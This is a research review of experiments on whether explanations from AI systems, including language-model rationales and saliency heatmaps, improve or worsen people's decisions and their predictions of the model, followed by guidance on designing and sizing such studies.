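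Written explanations did help the physicians in one respect, by making their confidence follow their accuracy more closely. The correlation was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without the AI (p = 0.018). Knowing when to be unsure can matter as much as a small gain in accuracy, because an unsure physician can refer the patient to a specialist.

Xu and colleagues also varied whether people saw the advice before or after making their own diagnosis. Among physicians with written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the advice came first. The order did not reliably affect final accuracy in either group, so the case for asking people to commit to an answer first rests on the pattern of deference, which has the weakness just described.

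### Written reasons to reject a proposal

An experiment with real funding proposals suggests that an explanation can affect one kind of advice more than another. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) asked 228 evaluators to screen 48 innovations, which produced 3,002 decisions. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, and the innovations were entries to a 2024 global health competition run by MIT Solve. One group worked alone, a second saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

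*AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports the latest results from researchers at Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington. AI recommendations improved evaluators' decisions when given without reasons but not when given with them, even though evaluators followed the recommendations with reasons more often. The reasons had their largest effect on recommendations to reject. Some of those recommendations were wrong by the standard of an independent expert panel, so evaluators who saw reasons rejected more entries that the panel would have passed. They also made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person correctly overrules the AI.

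A single acceptance rate would hide this pattern. If an explanation makes people accept "fail" recommendations more often but doesn't change how they respond to "pass" recommendations, the extra errors are all wrongly rejected entries, which nobody looks at again. The rationales may have been especially persuasive for rejections because GPT-4 named the criteria an entry failed, and almost any early-stage project has real weaknesses.

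It is less clear how much harm the rationales did. Finding an improvement in one group but not in the other does not show that the groups reliably differ, and Wright gives neither a direct comparison nor the size of the effects. The panel's view is also only a substitute for the truth, since nobody yet knows which projects will succeed.

### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

It is easier to tell whether explanations help people or only persuade them when the AI is right half the time, because accepting every answer is then no better than guessing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) used this design in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, with difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high-school graduates, who could follow an argument about such a problem but would rarely be able to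 solve it. Each participant saw eight answers from the language model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a bonus for each one they judged correctly.

There were five groups of 25. The first saw only the answers. The second also saw the reasoning trace, the long text that the model writes before it answers, and the third saw a summary of this trace. For the last two groups, a second model wrote explanations afterwards, which argued for the answer in one group and both for and against it in the other.

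| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided arguments made people accept answers whether or not they were correct. The table supports this only for one-sided arguments, which raised acceptance of right answers by 13.6 points and of wrong answers by 3.8. Traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong answers almost unchanged. Palod and colleagues also write that both increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But this share was highest in the group without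 explanations, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for traces and 43.9% for one-sided arguments.

All four groups with explanations were more accurate than the group without, so the experiment shows no sign of overall harm. Even the one-sided argument breaks even when the AI is correct only 22% of the time (3.8 ÷ 17.4). If these figures are right, it would help with almost any AI worth consulting.

People accepted wrong answers least often with the two-sided explanation, and there is good reason to expect this. A model told to argue for an answer will do so whether or not the answer is right, so its argument is little evidence that the answer is right. If the model must also argue against the answer, the reader can compare the two arguments, and a wrong answer should usually be easier to attack. But the result is uncertain, because each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers. The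 standard error of a difference between groups is therefore about 7 points, roughly as large as the 7.3-point fall for two-sided explanations. The main text reports no significance tests. The summaries moved both acceptance rates in the same directions by smaller amounts.

People's ratings were again a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They found the one-sided arguments helpful 83% of the time and the traces only 56.5%, although traces led to slightly higher accuracy. Participants accepted 86.7% of answers when they rated the trace helpful and 35.6% when they rated it unhelpful, but they judged answers more accurately when they rated the trace unhelpful (66.7% versus 55.8%). A confusing trace may have made them more cautious, or they may have rated the trace unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

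On problems that participants said they could solve at once, accuracy was 80.0% with the answer alone, 63.6% with a trace and 61.5% with two-sided arguments. An explanation may distract people who already know the answer, but the study deliberately recruited people who would seldom know it, and the gap may come from a small number of judgements.

### Wrong explanations of right advice

An AI can also give the right answer for a wrong reason. If its advice is always right, the second half of the formula is zero and accuracy equals the share of advice people accept. A wrong explanation can then do harm by making people reject good advice, or by teaching them something false that they use later.

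To test both possibilities, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Be Fooled*, asked 160 people to classify buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The participants classified six buildings alone, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then another six alone. At the end they described each style in their own words. The AI's answers were always correct, but in one group GPT-4o's explanations justified them with features of a different style. The explanations mentioned things visible in the photograph, so a quick look at the building would not expose the mistake.

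The table shows accuracy with and without the AI, and a score for how well people described the styles. A language model assigned the description scores and agreed well with two human raters.

| Group (40 people each) | With the AI | After its removal | Description score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at any stage | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Answers only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answers with correct explanations | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
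| Answers with wrong explanations | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

While the AI was available, people shown wrong explanations were less accurate than people shown correct ones (p = 0.021), because they rejected more right answers. The relevant comparison for harm is with people who saw only the answers, and people shown wrong explanations were not reliably less accurate than that group (p = 0.293).

Spitzer and colleagues argue that wrong explanations continue to do harm after the AI is removed. They call this a misinformation effect, a term from psychological research in which false information distorted people's memory of an event. Their evidence on accuracy is weak. After the AI was removed, people who had seen wrong explanations scored 2.1 points below those who had seen only answers (p = 0.356) and 12.1 points above those who had never had the AI. Accuracy fell by 22.7 points among people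 who had seen wrong explanations and by 22.5 points among those who had seen only answers, so the wrong explanations added almost nothing to the drop. Even the group that never had the AI scored more than nine points lower on the last six buildings, so losing the AI may not explain all of the drop in the other groups.

The descriptions are better evidence of a lasting effect. People who had read wrong explanations described the styles less accurately than people who had seen only answers (p = 0.046 after correction for multiple comparisons), but not reliably less accurately than people who had never used the AI. One interpretation is that participants learned to recognise the styles from the twelve correctly labelled buildings, but the wrong explanations distorted their understanding of what distinguishes one style from another. This could matter more in a job where people have to justify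 their decisions or teach others.

Spitzer and colleagues also summarise earlier work. In a 2024 experiment on identifying birds, Morrison and colleagues found that incorrect explanations could deceive people who knew nothing about birds. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), by Kayser and colleagues, found that in health care an explanation's usefulness depends on whether it is factually correct. An explanation can therefore be unsafe to show even when the answer it accompanies is correct.

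### Worse than the data alone

LIME and SHAP are two of the most widely used methods for explaining models that use tables of data. LIME fits a simple model to the task model's behaviour around a single input. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a base value among the input's features, using a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment by Jesus and colleagues in which people were less accurate with either method than with the raw data alone.

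This is a serious result for anyone deciding whether to introduce such a system, but it does not show that the explanations did harm. People who saw only the raw data had neither the model's advice nor an explanation, so the advice itself could have caused the loss. Suppose people are right 75% of the time with the data alone, 70% when they also see the model's prediction, and 72% when they see the prediction with an explanation. The explanation then improves accuracy by two percentage points, even though people would have done better without the system.

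Another 2021 experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, is closer to the case in the formula. According to Lukassen and colleagues, the explanations in it made people accept more incorrect recommendations but did not make the human and the AI more accurate together.

Lukassen and colleagues tested written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use, with language models in place of human readers. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks. In one task, the models had to detect when abnormal inputs made a forecast unreliable, and they appeared to do this less well when the explanation made those inputs sound reasonable. People might react differently, but an explanation that can make any input sound reasonable is a risk for human readers too.

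### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some of the best results for explanations come from specialists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 real cases each, with scans and a short patient description. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a step-by-step account of how the findings led to a diagnosis.

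Radiologists who saw the step-by-step account were 12.2 points more accurate than those without help (p = 0.001) and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis (p = 0.040). When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they adopted the diagnosis 30.4% of the time, about as often as radiologists who saw the plain diagnosis (30.6%). Radiologists who saw the ranked list adopted a wrong first choice 80.0% of the time, the highest rate of overreliance, even though the list also gave them alternatives.

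Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4's diagnoses were right in 80% of cases when it was asked to reason step by step, compared with 75% for the plain output and 65% for the first item on the list. The step-by-step account still had an advantage over the plain output in a regression that controlled for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct (p = 0.016). It had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in all three forms, but this left fewer cases and may have removed those where help mattered most. The acceptance rates for wrong advice are also not directly comparable, because GPT-4 did not make its mistakes on the same cases in each form.

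Dermatologists gained less. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports that 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles) of 79.9% with the AI's prediction alone and 82.7% with an explanation added (p = 0.013). With explanations, 34 of them improved, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. The same people worked in both conditions, so practice may account for some of the gain if the explanations came second. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* reports that similar explanations raised trust and confidence among 116 clinicians but did not raise their accuracy.

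Explanations can also make people follow an AI less, which helps if its advice is bad. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations from language models increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the responses reduced reliance on the wrong ones, as did links to sources. A visible contradiction gives even non-specialists a reason to doubt the answer. In the architecture experiment, however, the advice was always right, so any doubt a wrong explanation raised could only lower accuracy.

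How difficult the advice was to check may explain much of the difference between these results. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues review 2023 work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who argued that explanations can reduce overreliance if they make the advice easier to verify. A radiologist can compare each step of an explanation with the scan. The lay participants in the mole experiment could find the uneven border that the text described, but they lacked the medical knowledge to check whether it indicated cancer.

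## Testing an explanation on people

Many of the experiments described so far could not show whether an explanation did harm, because they had no group without explanations, used explanations that gave away the answer, or tested too few people. Researchers can avoid all of these problems, but only if they plan for them before the experiment starts.

### The test in order

The researcher first chooses whether to measure how well people predict the model or how well they make decisions with its help. Her choice has to match the intended use of the explanation, because in the apartment experiment the same display helped people predict the model but hurt their decisions. She should also record her choice before collecting data. Otherwise she could measure accuracy, confidence and speed, and report whichever favours the explanation. The steps below test how well people predict the model.

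Next, the researcher randomly assigns different people to each arm, meaning each version of the material. One arm gets the explanation and another gets none. Testing each person before and after the explanation takes fewer people, and Hase and Bansal (2020) used this design in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Their participants studied 16 examples, predicted the model's output on new inputs, studied the same examples again with explanations, and then predicted the output on the same new inputs again. Colin and colleagues object that people also learn from the repetition. If practice raises scores by six points and the explanation lowers them by four, a before-and-after test shows a gain of two. With separate arms, both groups have had the same practice, so the four-point loss is visible.

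It is best to remove careless participants before assigning people to groups. A confusing explanation can make weaker participants fail attention checks more often during the test. If the researcher drops everyone who fails, the group given the explanation keeps mostly its stronger participants, and its average score rises even if the explanation helped no one.

Everyone then studies the same examples and the task model's outputs for them. As in *ConSim*, the task model should be wrong on about half of the examples and test inputs, so that people can't score well by naming the true class. *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery* (2025) describes a test without this safeguard, in which the models were right on 80% to 90% of the texts. Participants first classified texts without explanations, then predicted the model's outputs with an explanation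 on screen.

To prevent label leakage, participants don't see the explanation during the test, as in the tests by Poché and colleagues. The test therefore partly measures memory, and some of Hase and Bansal's participants said they struggled to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues therefore kept the latest training examples available during each test. Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, instead gave one test example after every two training examples.

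If a study measures decision quality, the explanation should stay on screen, because that is how people will use it. Counterfactual simulation is a compromise in which the participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the output for an altered version of the input. The explanation can't state the answer, but it can hint at it if most alterations leave the output unchanged. Hase and Bansal chose alterations that changed the output half the time.

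Finally, the researcher scores each answer against the task model's output rather than the correct answer, so that people get credit for predicting the model's errors.

### Three experiments with heatmaps

Colin and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They collected data from 1,150 people online and analyzed the 723 who passed their checks. In one task, a classifier told huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow. In another, a classifier separated two families of leaves that non-experts can't distinguish by shape. The third task used two species of fox that a classifier often confused.

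Each participant took part in only one arm of one task. There were three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images. The eight arms, with about 30 people each, were six heatmap methods, the placebo heatmap and no explanation.

The score is the ratio introduced at the start, measured after people have studied K examples:

Utility-K = P(ψ⁽ᴷ⁾(x) = f(x)) ÷ P(ψ⁽⁰⁾(x) = f(x)).

Here f is the classifier, ψ⁽ᴷ⁾ is a person who studied K examples with explanations, and ψ⁽⁰⁾ is a person who studied the same examples without them. Colin and colleagues define the overall Utility as the area under the Utility-K curve, and their published scores match the average of the three ratios. These are the figures for Grad-CAM on huskies and wolves.

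| Examples studied | Grad-CAM | No explanation | Utility-K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77.6% | 55.7% | 1.39 |
| 10 | 85.7% | 66.2% | 1.29 |
| 15 | 84.1% | 62.9% | 1.34 |

The average is 1.34, so people who had studied Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the classifier about a third more often than people who had not. The next table gives the Utility of every method, with an asterisk where the difference from no explanation was significant.

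| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Placebo | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

All six significant differences are gains. Only SmoothGrad helped reliably on two tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence that a method will help on another. Colin and colleagues suggest that Grad-CAM's coarse heatmaps suit a classifier that uses the background, while Saliency's finer maps suit one that uses the veins and edges of leaves.

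### What the placebo adds

Colin and colleagues included the placebo because any picture beside the training images might make people pay more attention, which could account for some of Grad-CAM's gain. The placebo scored close to 1 on all three tasks, which makes this unlikely.

A placebo can also help explain why people do worse with an explanation than without one. It carries no information about the classifier, so any harm it does must come from its presence. It may take time and attention away from the images, or people may invent a rule to fit the highlighted regions. On the foxes, the placebo's Utility was 0.94, in the middle of the real heatmaps' range of 0.90 to 1.00. If those heatmaps did some harm, distraction alone could account for it, even if they described the classifier correctly.

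However, the evidence for distraction is weak. Accuracy in the three sessions with the foxes was 60.7%, 59.2% and 48.5% with the placebo, compared with 58.8%, 62.2% and 58.8% without explanations. The placebo group was ahead in the first session, and most of its overall shortfall comes from the last. Over all three sessions, the gap is 3.8 points. Its standard error is about 2.8 points if every guess was independent, and larger if some participants were generally better than others.

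The placebo may also have been more informative on some tasks than on others. It highlights whatever stands out in a photograph, which is probably the dog in a photograph of a husky in the snow. The classifier relied on the background, so this placebo could have pointed people away from the right answer. A heatmap taken from a different photograph would be a more neutral control.

### Why faithfulness scores did not predict usefulness

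Colin and colleagues also looked for a property that predicted which heatmaps would help. The least useful methods were among the most faithful when scored by deleting the marked pixels. Two other common faithfulness metrics, Insertion and μFidelity, were no better at predicting Utility. Simpler heatmaps, which compress to smaller files, were more useful on the huskies and wolves, but simplicity did not explain the failure on the foxes.

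The most promising measure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. As with Peeky and Stretchy, a highlighted region shows which part of the image the classifier uses but not which property of that part matters, and the ears of the two fox species look much alike. All six methods had high similarity scores on the foxes, at least 0.378. But similarity can't be the whole explanation, because Integrated Gradients helped people on the leaves even though it scored 0.411 there, higher than on the foxes.

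Heatmaps from different methods differ in many ways besides faithfulness, so this comparison can't show whether faithfulness matters. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied faithfulness directly. They generated graphs of a signal over time in which a known stretch determined the graph's class, and highlighted a stretch that overlapped it by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Two hundred people, split among the four levels, each made 20 predictions with feedback and then 20 without.

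Accuracy was lower at 70% and 55% overlap than at 100%, but no lower at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Faithfulness therefore seems to matter, but people may not notice small differences in it, and the heatmaps researchers usually compare often differ only slightly.

Every group received an explanation, so the experiment cannot show when an unfaithful one becomes worse than none. The highlighting also stayed on screen during the test, but it posed little risk of label leakage because it showed where to look and not which class to choose.

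### Text, tables and a linear model

Explanations have helped people less in experiments on text than in those on huskies and leaves. Hase and Bansal tested five kinds of explanation with 32 undergraduates, using one neural network that classified film reviews and another that predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They balanced the inputs between those the model got right and those it got wrong, and collected 2,166 responses.

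LIME raised accuracy on the census records by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). A method that compares each input with a typical example, called a prototype, raised accuracy on altered inputs by 9.5 points (p = 0.032). None of the other effects was significant. The two positive results are suggestive at best, because Hase and Bansal report 20 such tests, ten grouped by type of data and ten by type of task. Even if no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 would be significant by chance.

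A linear model's coefficients are a complete and faithful explanation, so it might seem an easier case. Arora and colleagues tested a linear model that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake by adding up a weight for each word, along with a BERT classifier trained for the same task. The study had 173 participants, about 25 in each group. During training, participants could edit a review and watch the model's prediction change, and groups with explanations also saw the important words highlighted.

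| Model | Explanation | Simulation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | None | 53.1% |
| Linear | Word weights | 54.5% |
| BERT | None | 57.1% |
| BERT | LIME | 56.4% |
| BERT | Integrated gradients | 56.6% |
| BERT | Word weights from a linear imitation of BERT | 60.5% |
| BERT | The same weights with a list of 40 important words | 55.7% |

No explanation reliably changed simulation accuracy, even for the linear model. In the apartment experiment, showing coefficients clearly improved it, but only when there were two. A linear model with a weight for every word has too many weights for anyone to keep in mind.

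The participants may have been judging the reviews themselves instead of simulating the models. People can tell fake hotel reviews from genuine ones only about 60% of the time, and BERT was right on 89.8% of them. If people's errors are unrelated to BERT's, someone who ignores BERT and judges each review will agree with it in 0.6 × 89.8 + 0.4 × 10.2 = 58% of cases, which is almost exactly what the groups scored.

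Arora and colleagues also asked participants to edit reviews so that the model became less confident in its original answer. People who had trained with the list of 40 words reversed BERT's answer on 31.6% of test reviews, compared with 12.4% for people who had trained without explanations. The group that trained with the list, whose simulation accuracy was 55.7%, had learned which words affect BERT's answer but not how all the words in a review combine to produce it. An explanation may therefore have taught people something even when a study finds no change in their simulation accuracy.

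The editing results are less clear for the linear model. Arora and colleagues describe the benefit of the word weights in the test phase as significant at the 5% level, but their regression table gives an estimate of 2.9 points with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 6.0, which includes zero.

### A small gain in accuracy and a large gain in confidence

More recent work tests explanations that language models write about their own answers. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) reports a study in which 28 volunteers saw GPT-4's answer to a yes-or-no question and predicted its answer to a related one, before and after reading its explanation. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

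The human results in Hong and Roth's study are weaker than their conclusion that the explanations consistently improved predictions by both people and language models. People's accuracy rose for five of the seven kinds of related question, stayed the same for one and fell by two points for another. The overall gain was two points, with a standard error of about 2.6 points if the 700 predictions in each phase were independent. Confidence rose much more than any gain in accuracy could justify.

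The volunteers' written reasons show how an explanation can turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One explanation made a plausible comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs. The comparison did not determine the model's next answer, but a volunteer inferred from it that the model would call police work dangerous, and abandoned a correct prediction.

Confidence also rises when people read more into an explanation than it contains. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2023) asked 200 people to judge statements about four kinds of explanation. The explanations supported some of the statements and left others open. For example, an explanation may list changes that would get a loan application approved without showing which feature matters most to the model. People over-interpreted the easiest explanations most often, and those who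 did so tended to be overconfident. Adding a few such statements to the end of a test would reveal false beliefs that the prediction task missed. Baer and colleagues also found that some participants predicted the AI's outputs accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what it had used.

### Arms that locate the cause

Comparing people who see an explanation with people who see none can show that the explanation does harm, but not whether the decomposition, the labels or the importance scores are responsible. Extra study arms that each change one part of the explanation could narrow down the cause.

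In *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes*, Xie, Wiegreffe and Riedl (2022) tested explanations for a model that answered two-step questions, such as who the mother of a certain company's founder is. The explanation split each question into two simpler ones and gave the model's answers to both. Fifty people judged whether the model's answer to the original question was right, which it was half the time.

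| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Main question and answer | 58.2% |
| The same, with the simpler questions | 56.6% |
| The same, with the simpler questions and the model's answers to them | 63.5% |
| Main question without its answer, with the simpler questions and answers | 53.1% |

The gain came only when people could compare the answers to the simpler questions with the main answer (p = 0.01). Xie and colleagues needed the intermediate arm to find out that splitting the question did not help by itself.

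No study with people appears to have run the following proposed design for concept explanations. Suppose people correctly predict 70% of the task model's outputs without an explanation and 65% with PCA concepts. Each new arm would keep the same task, examples and layout, and change one other thing.

| Arm | Change to the PCA explanation | Result that would point to a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | Labels and signs come from random directions | Accuracy of 65% would suggest distraction |
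| Shuffled labels | Concepts exchange labels | Accuracy of 65% would suggest that the original pairing of labels and scores taught readers nothing useful |
| Flipped signs | Every plus becomes a minus, and the reverse | Accuracy above 65% would suggest that the original signs misled readers |
| Other decomposition | NMF or rotated PCA, with the same labelling method and number of concepts | Accuracy of 70% or more would suggest that PCA's directions are at fault |

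Flipping the signs tests whether two-ended concepts mislead people in the way described earlier. If they do, flipping should help. It could also make some concepts clearer and others less clear, so the researcher should include test inputs that depend on particular concepts.

If shuffling the labels makes no difference, either the original labels or the original importance scores could have been wrong. Readers see only pairs of labels and scores, so swapping the labels of two concepts produces the same page as swapping their scores. Another arm could separate these possibilities by keeping the PCA directions and scores but using labels that people have checked against many examples. If accuracy is higher with the checked labels, the original labels were wrong.

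### How many people the test needs

To plan the test, the researcher chooses the smallest loss she wants to detect. For a fall from 70% to 65%, the usual formula for the number of guesses in each arm is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning that the test will detect a loss of this size four times out of five. With p₁ = 0.70 and p₂ = 0.65,

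n = 7.84 × (0.21 + 0.2275) ÷ 0.0025 = 1,372.

This is about twice the 700 guesses mentioned at the start for a similar gap. With 700, the test would miss a real five-point loss about half the time.

The formula assumes that guesses are independent, but a person who does well on one input tends to do well on others. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of variation in guesses due to differences between people. If it is 0.05 and each person makes 20 guesses, the number of guesses must be multiplied by 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each arm then needs 1,372 × 1.95 ÷ 20, or about 134 people.

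Asking each person for more answers helps only a little. With 40 answers each, the test still needs about 102 people per arm. A higher correlation between one person's answers has a larger effect. At a correlation of 0.20, with 20 answers each, the number rises to about 330 per arm. A correlation that high may be realistic for some tasks. Baer and colleagues found that lower correctness reduced the number of people who predicted well, rather than lowering everyone's accuracy equally. When some participants find the rule and others keep guessing, the correlation is high. A pilot study can estimate the correlation.

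By these standards, most experiments in this field are small. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each arm, and each person gave 21 answers. With a correlation of 0.05 between answers from the same person, the fox experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a loss only if the loss was about 11 points or more.

Adding arms to find the cause of the harm raises the number of participants further. The proposed design has seven arms, including the original explanation, no explanation and the checked labels. It compares the original explanation with no explanation and with each of the five altered versions, which makes six comparisons. Correcting for multiple tests raises the number needed to about 207 people per arm, or about 1,450 in total. Comparing the original explanation with no explanation first, and adding the other arms only if the original does harm, would require fewer people.

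If every participant sees the same 20 test inputs, the result may depend on a few unusual ones, however many people take part. Arora and colleagues divided their participants among five sets of test reviews to reduce this risk.

### When no significant difference is not reassurance

A non-significant difference is compatible with no effect, but it may also be compatible with a serious loss. Hase and Bansal found that prototypes changed accuracy on new inputs by −2.6 points, with a 95% interval of about ±9.6 points, so the true effect could reasonably be anything from a loss of 12 points to a gain of 7. The experiment was too imprecise to show that the explanation was harmless, though a developer who read only the p-value (0.566) might conclude that it was.

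To show that an explanation is acceptably safe, the researcher sets a harm margin, the largest loss she will tolerate. Medical researchers do the same when they test whether a cheaper drug is no worse than the standard one. With a margin of three points, for example, the 95% interval for the effect leads to one of four conclusions.

| Interval for the effect | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| −8 to −4 | The explanation does harm, and by more than the margin |
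| −2.5 to −0.5 | The explanation does harm, but by less than the margin |
| −2 to +3 | Any harm is smaller than the margin |
| −12 to +7 | The test was too small to decide |

The researcher has to choose the margin, the largest loss in prediction accuracy she will accept, before she sees the results. Otherwise she could widen it until the explanation passes. The margin should reflect how much harm a wrong prediction would do. A loss of three points may be tolerable in a tool for sorting film reviews but unacceptable in one for auditing a medical model.

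A stricter margin requires many more people. Suppose accuracy is 70% and the explanation has no effect. With the same assumptions as before, an 80% chance of ruling out a five-point loss takes about 129 people per arm. Ruling out a three-point loss takes about 357 per arm, and a two-point loss about 803.

### Which errors and which readers

The average effect depends on how often the task model was right on the test inputs. In this invented example, an explanation makes readers expect the correct answer more often, whether or not the model gives that answer.

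| | Model right | Model wrong | Average if half the inputs are errors | Average if one in ten is an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 80% | 60% | 70% | 78% |
| With explanation | 90% | 40% | 65% | 85% |

The explanation lowers readers' accuracy by five points on a balanced test but raises it by seven on an ordinary mix of inputs. Neither average shows the most important fact for an auditor, which is that readers given the explanation foresee 40% of the model's errors instead of 60%. The researcher should therefore report accuracy separately for inputs the model got right and inputs it got wrong. As the mole experiment showed, the researcher should also report acceptance of advice separately for these two groups.

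Researchers should also split results by type of reader. In the dermatology study, wrong advice lowered the accuracy of lay people and barely changed that of physicians, so an average over both groups would have understated the effect on lay people and overstated it for physicians. Education, technical background and the ability to read graphs, all of which Xuan and colleagues recorded, are sensible ways to group participants. Researchers should measure these before the test, because a confusing explanation could change how participants rate their own skills.

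Each extra split makes a striking result more likely to appear by chance, so the researcher should name the important groups in advance. She should also test whether the effects in two groups differ from each other, because a loss can be significant among novices and not among experts even when the two losses are nearly equal. Detecting a five-point difference between the effects in two equally large groups takes about four times as many people as detecting a five-point effect overall.

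## Testing an explanation on language models instead of people

The seven-arm study proposed in the previous section would need about 1,450 people making 20 guesses each, or 29,000 guesses in all. In the main experiment of *ConSim*, GPT-4o-mini made about 490,000 guesses for around seven dollars. At that price, a researcher can test every decomposition on several datasets and repeat the test until even a loss of one or two points is statistically clear. Cost limits what researchers can test with people. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, point out that most user studies compare only a few explanation methods, often chosen because they are popular.

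### What links these scores to human ones

Language models' guesses are easy to collect, but they help only if they reveal something about human readers. In *ConSim*, Poché and colleagues cite early work by De Bona and colleagues (2024) as evidence that studies using language models instead of people tend to reach conclusions that correlate with those of human studies. They also admit that there is no proof for their own ranking.

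Even if people and language models ranked explanations in the same order, they could disagree about which ones do harm. These numbers are invented.

| Reader | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70% | 72% | 66% |
| Language model | 60% | 68% | 63% |

People and the language model both do better with explanation A than with explanation B. But B lowers people's accuracy by four points and raises the language model's by three, so a researcher who tested only the language model would call B helpful. This can happen even when the two rankings are highly correlated.

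One direct comparison suggests that language models are poor substitutes for people in these tests. Hong and Roth asked volunteers to predict GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions, with and without an explanation, and gave the same task to two language models. On the questions that people had answered, a language model's guess matched the person's 60.1% of the time without the explanation and 59.1% with it, while a coin flip would match about 50% of the time. Explanations raised the weaker language model's accuracy by about 31 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, but the volunteers' by only two.

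Some of that difference may come from how the results were averaged and scored. The language models' averages cover explanations from three task models, while the volunteers saw only GPT-4's. The language models could also decline to guess, and this seems to have counted as an error, because without explanations the weaker model was right on only 40.5% of one kind of yes-or-no question, below the 50% expected from random guessing. If an explanation made that model guess more often, its accuracy would rise even if its guesses were no better.

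### Four simulators and three kinds of explanation

The largest test of language models as simulators is the 2026 replication of *ConSim*, in which Poché and colleagues used six datasets. The biographies, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes came from the original study. The other three were AG News, a set of news stories labelled by topic, and two collections of texts labelled with emotions. The full set of biographies and one of the emotion collections, GoEmotions, each have 28 categories. From these two datasets, the researchers tested groups of three classes that the task model often confuses, such as anger, annoyance and neutral. This gave ten settings across the six datasets, four of them from the biographies.

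In each setting, they drew texts as in *ConSim*, with the task model wrong on half of them. But they made 50 draws and pooled them in groups of five, so each score is based on 100 predictions instead of 20. The project used 590 hours on H100 processors.

Poché and colleagues also tested two kinds of explanation other than concepts. Ten attribution methods marked important words in the learning examples, and two language models wrote rationales justifying the task model's outputs. As in *ConSim*, the test inputs came without explanations.

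With Qwen-3.5-9B as the simulator, the decompositions ranked much as before. The sparse autoencoder came first, ICA and a variant of NMF also beat no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. But when the class names were visible, no two methods differed by more than about two points on average. The sparse autoencoder led each of the other decompositions by 1.3 to 1.8 points. The attribution methods were even closer together, and none of the 45 differences between them was significant.

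Poché and colleagues then tested the highest-ranked method of each kind on four simulators. The table shows whether accuracy changed significantly compared with the matching prompt without explanations. Class names were visible throughout.

| Explanation in the prompt | Qwen-3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B | Phi-4 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts for each class, no examples | Gain | Gain | Gain | No reliable change |
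| Concepts for each class, with examples | Gain | No reliable change | Gain | Loss |
| Concepts for each class and each example | Gain | Gain | Gain | Loss |
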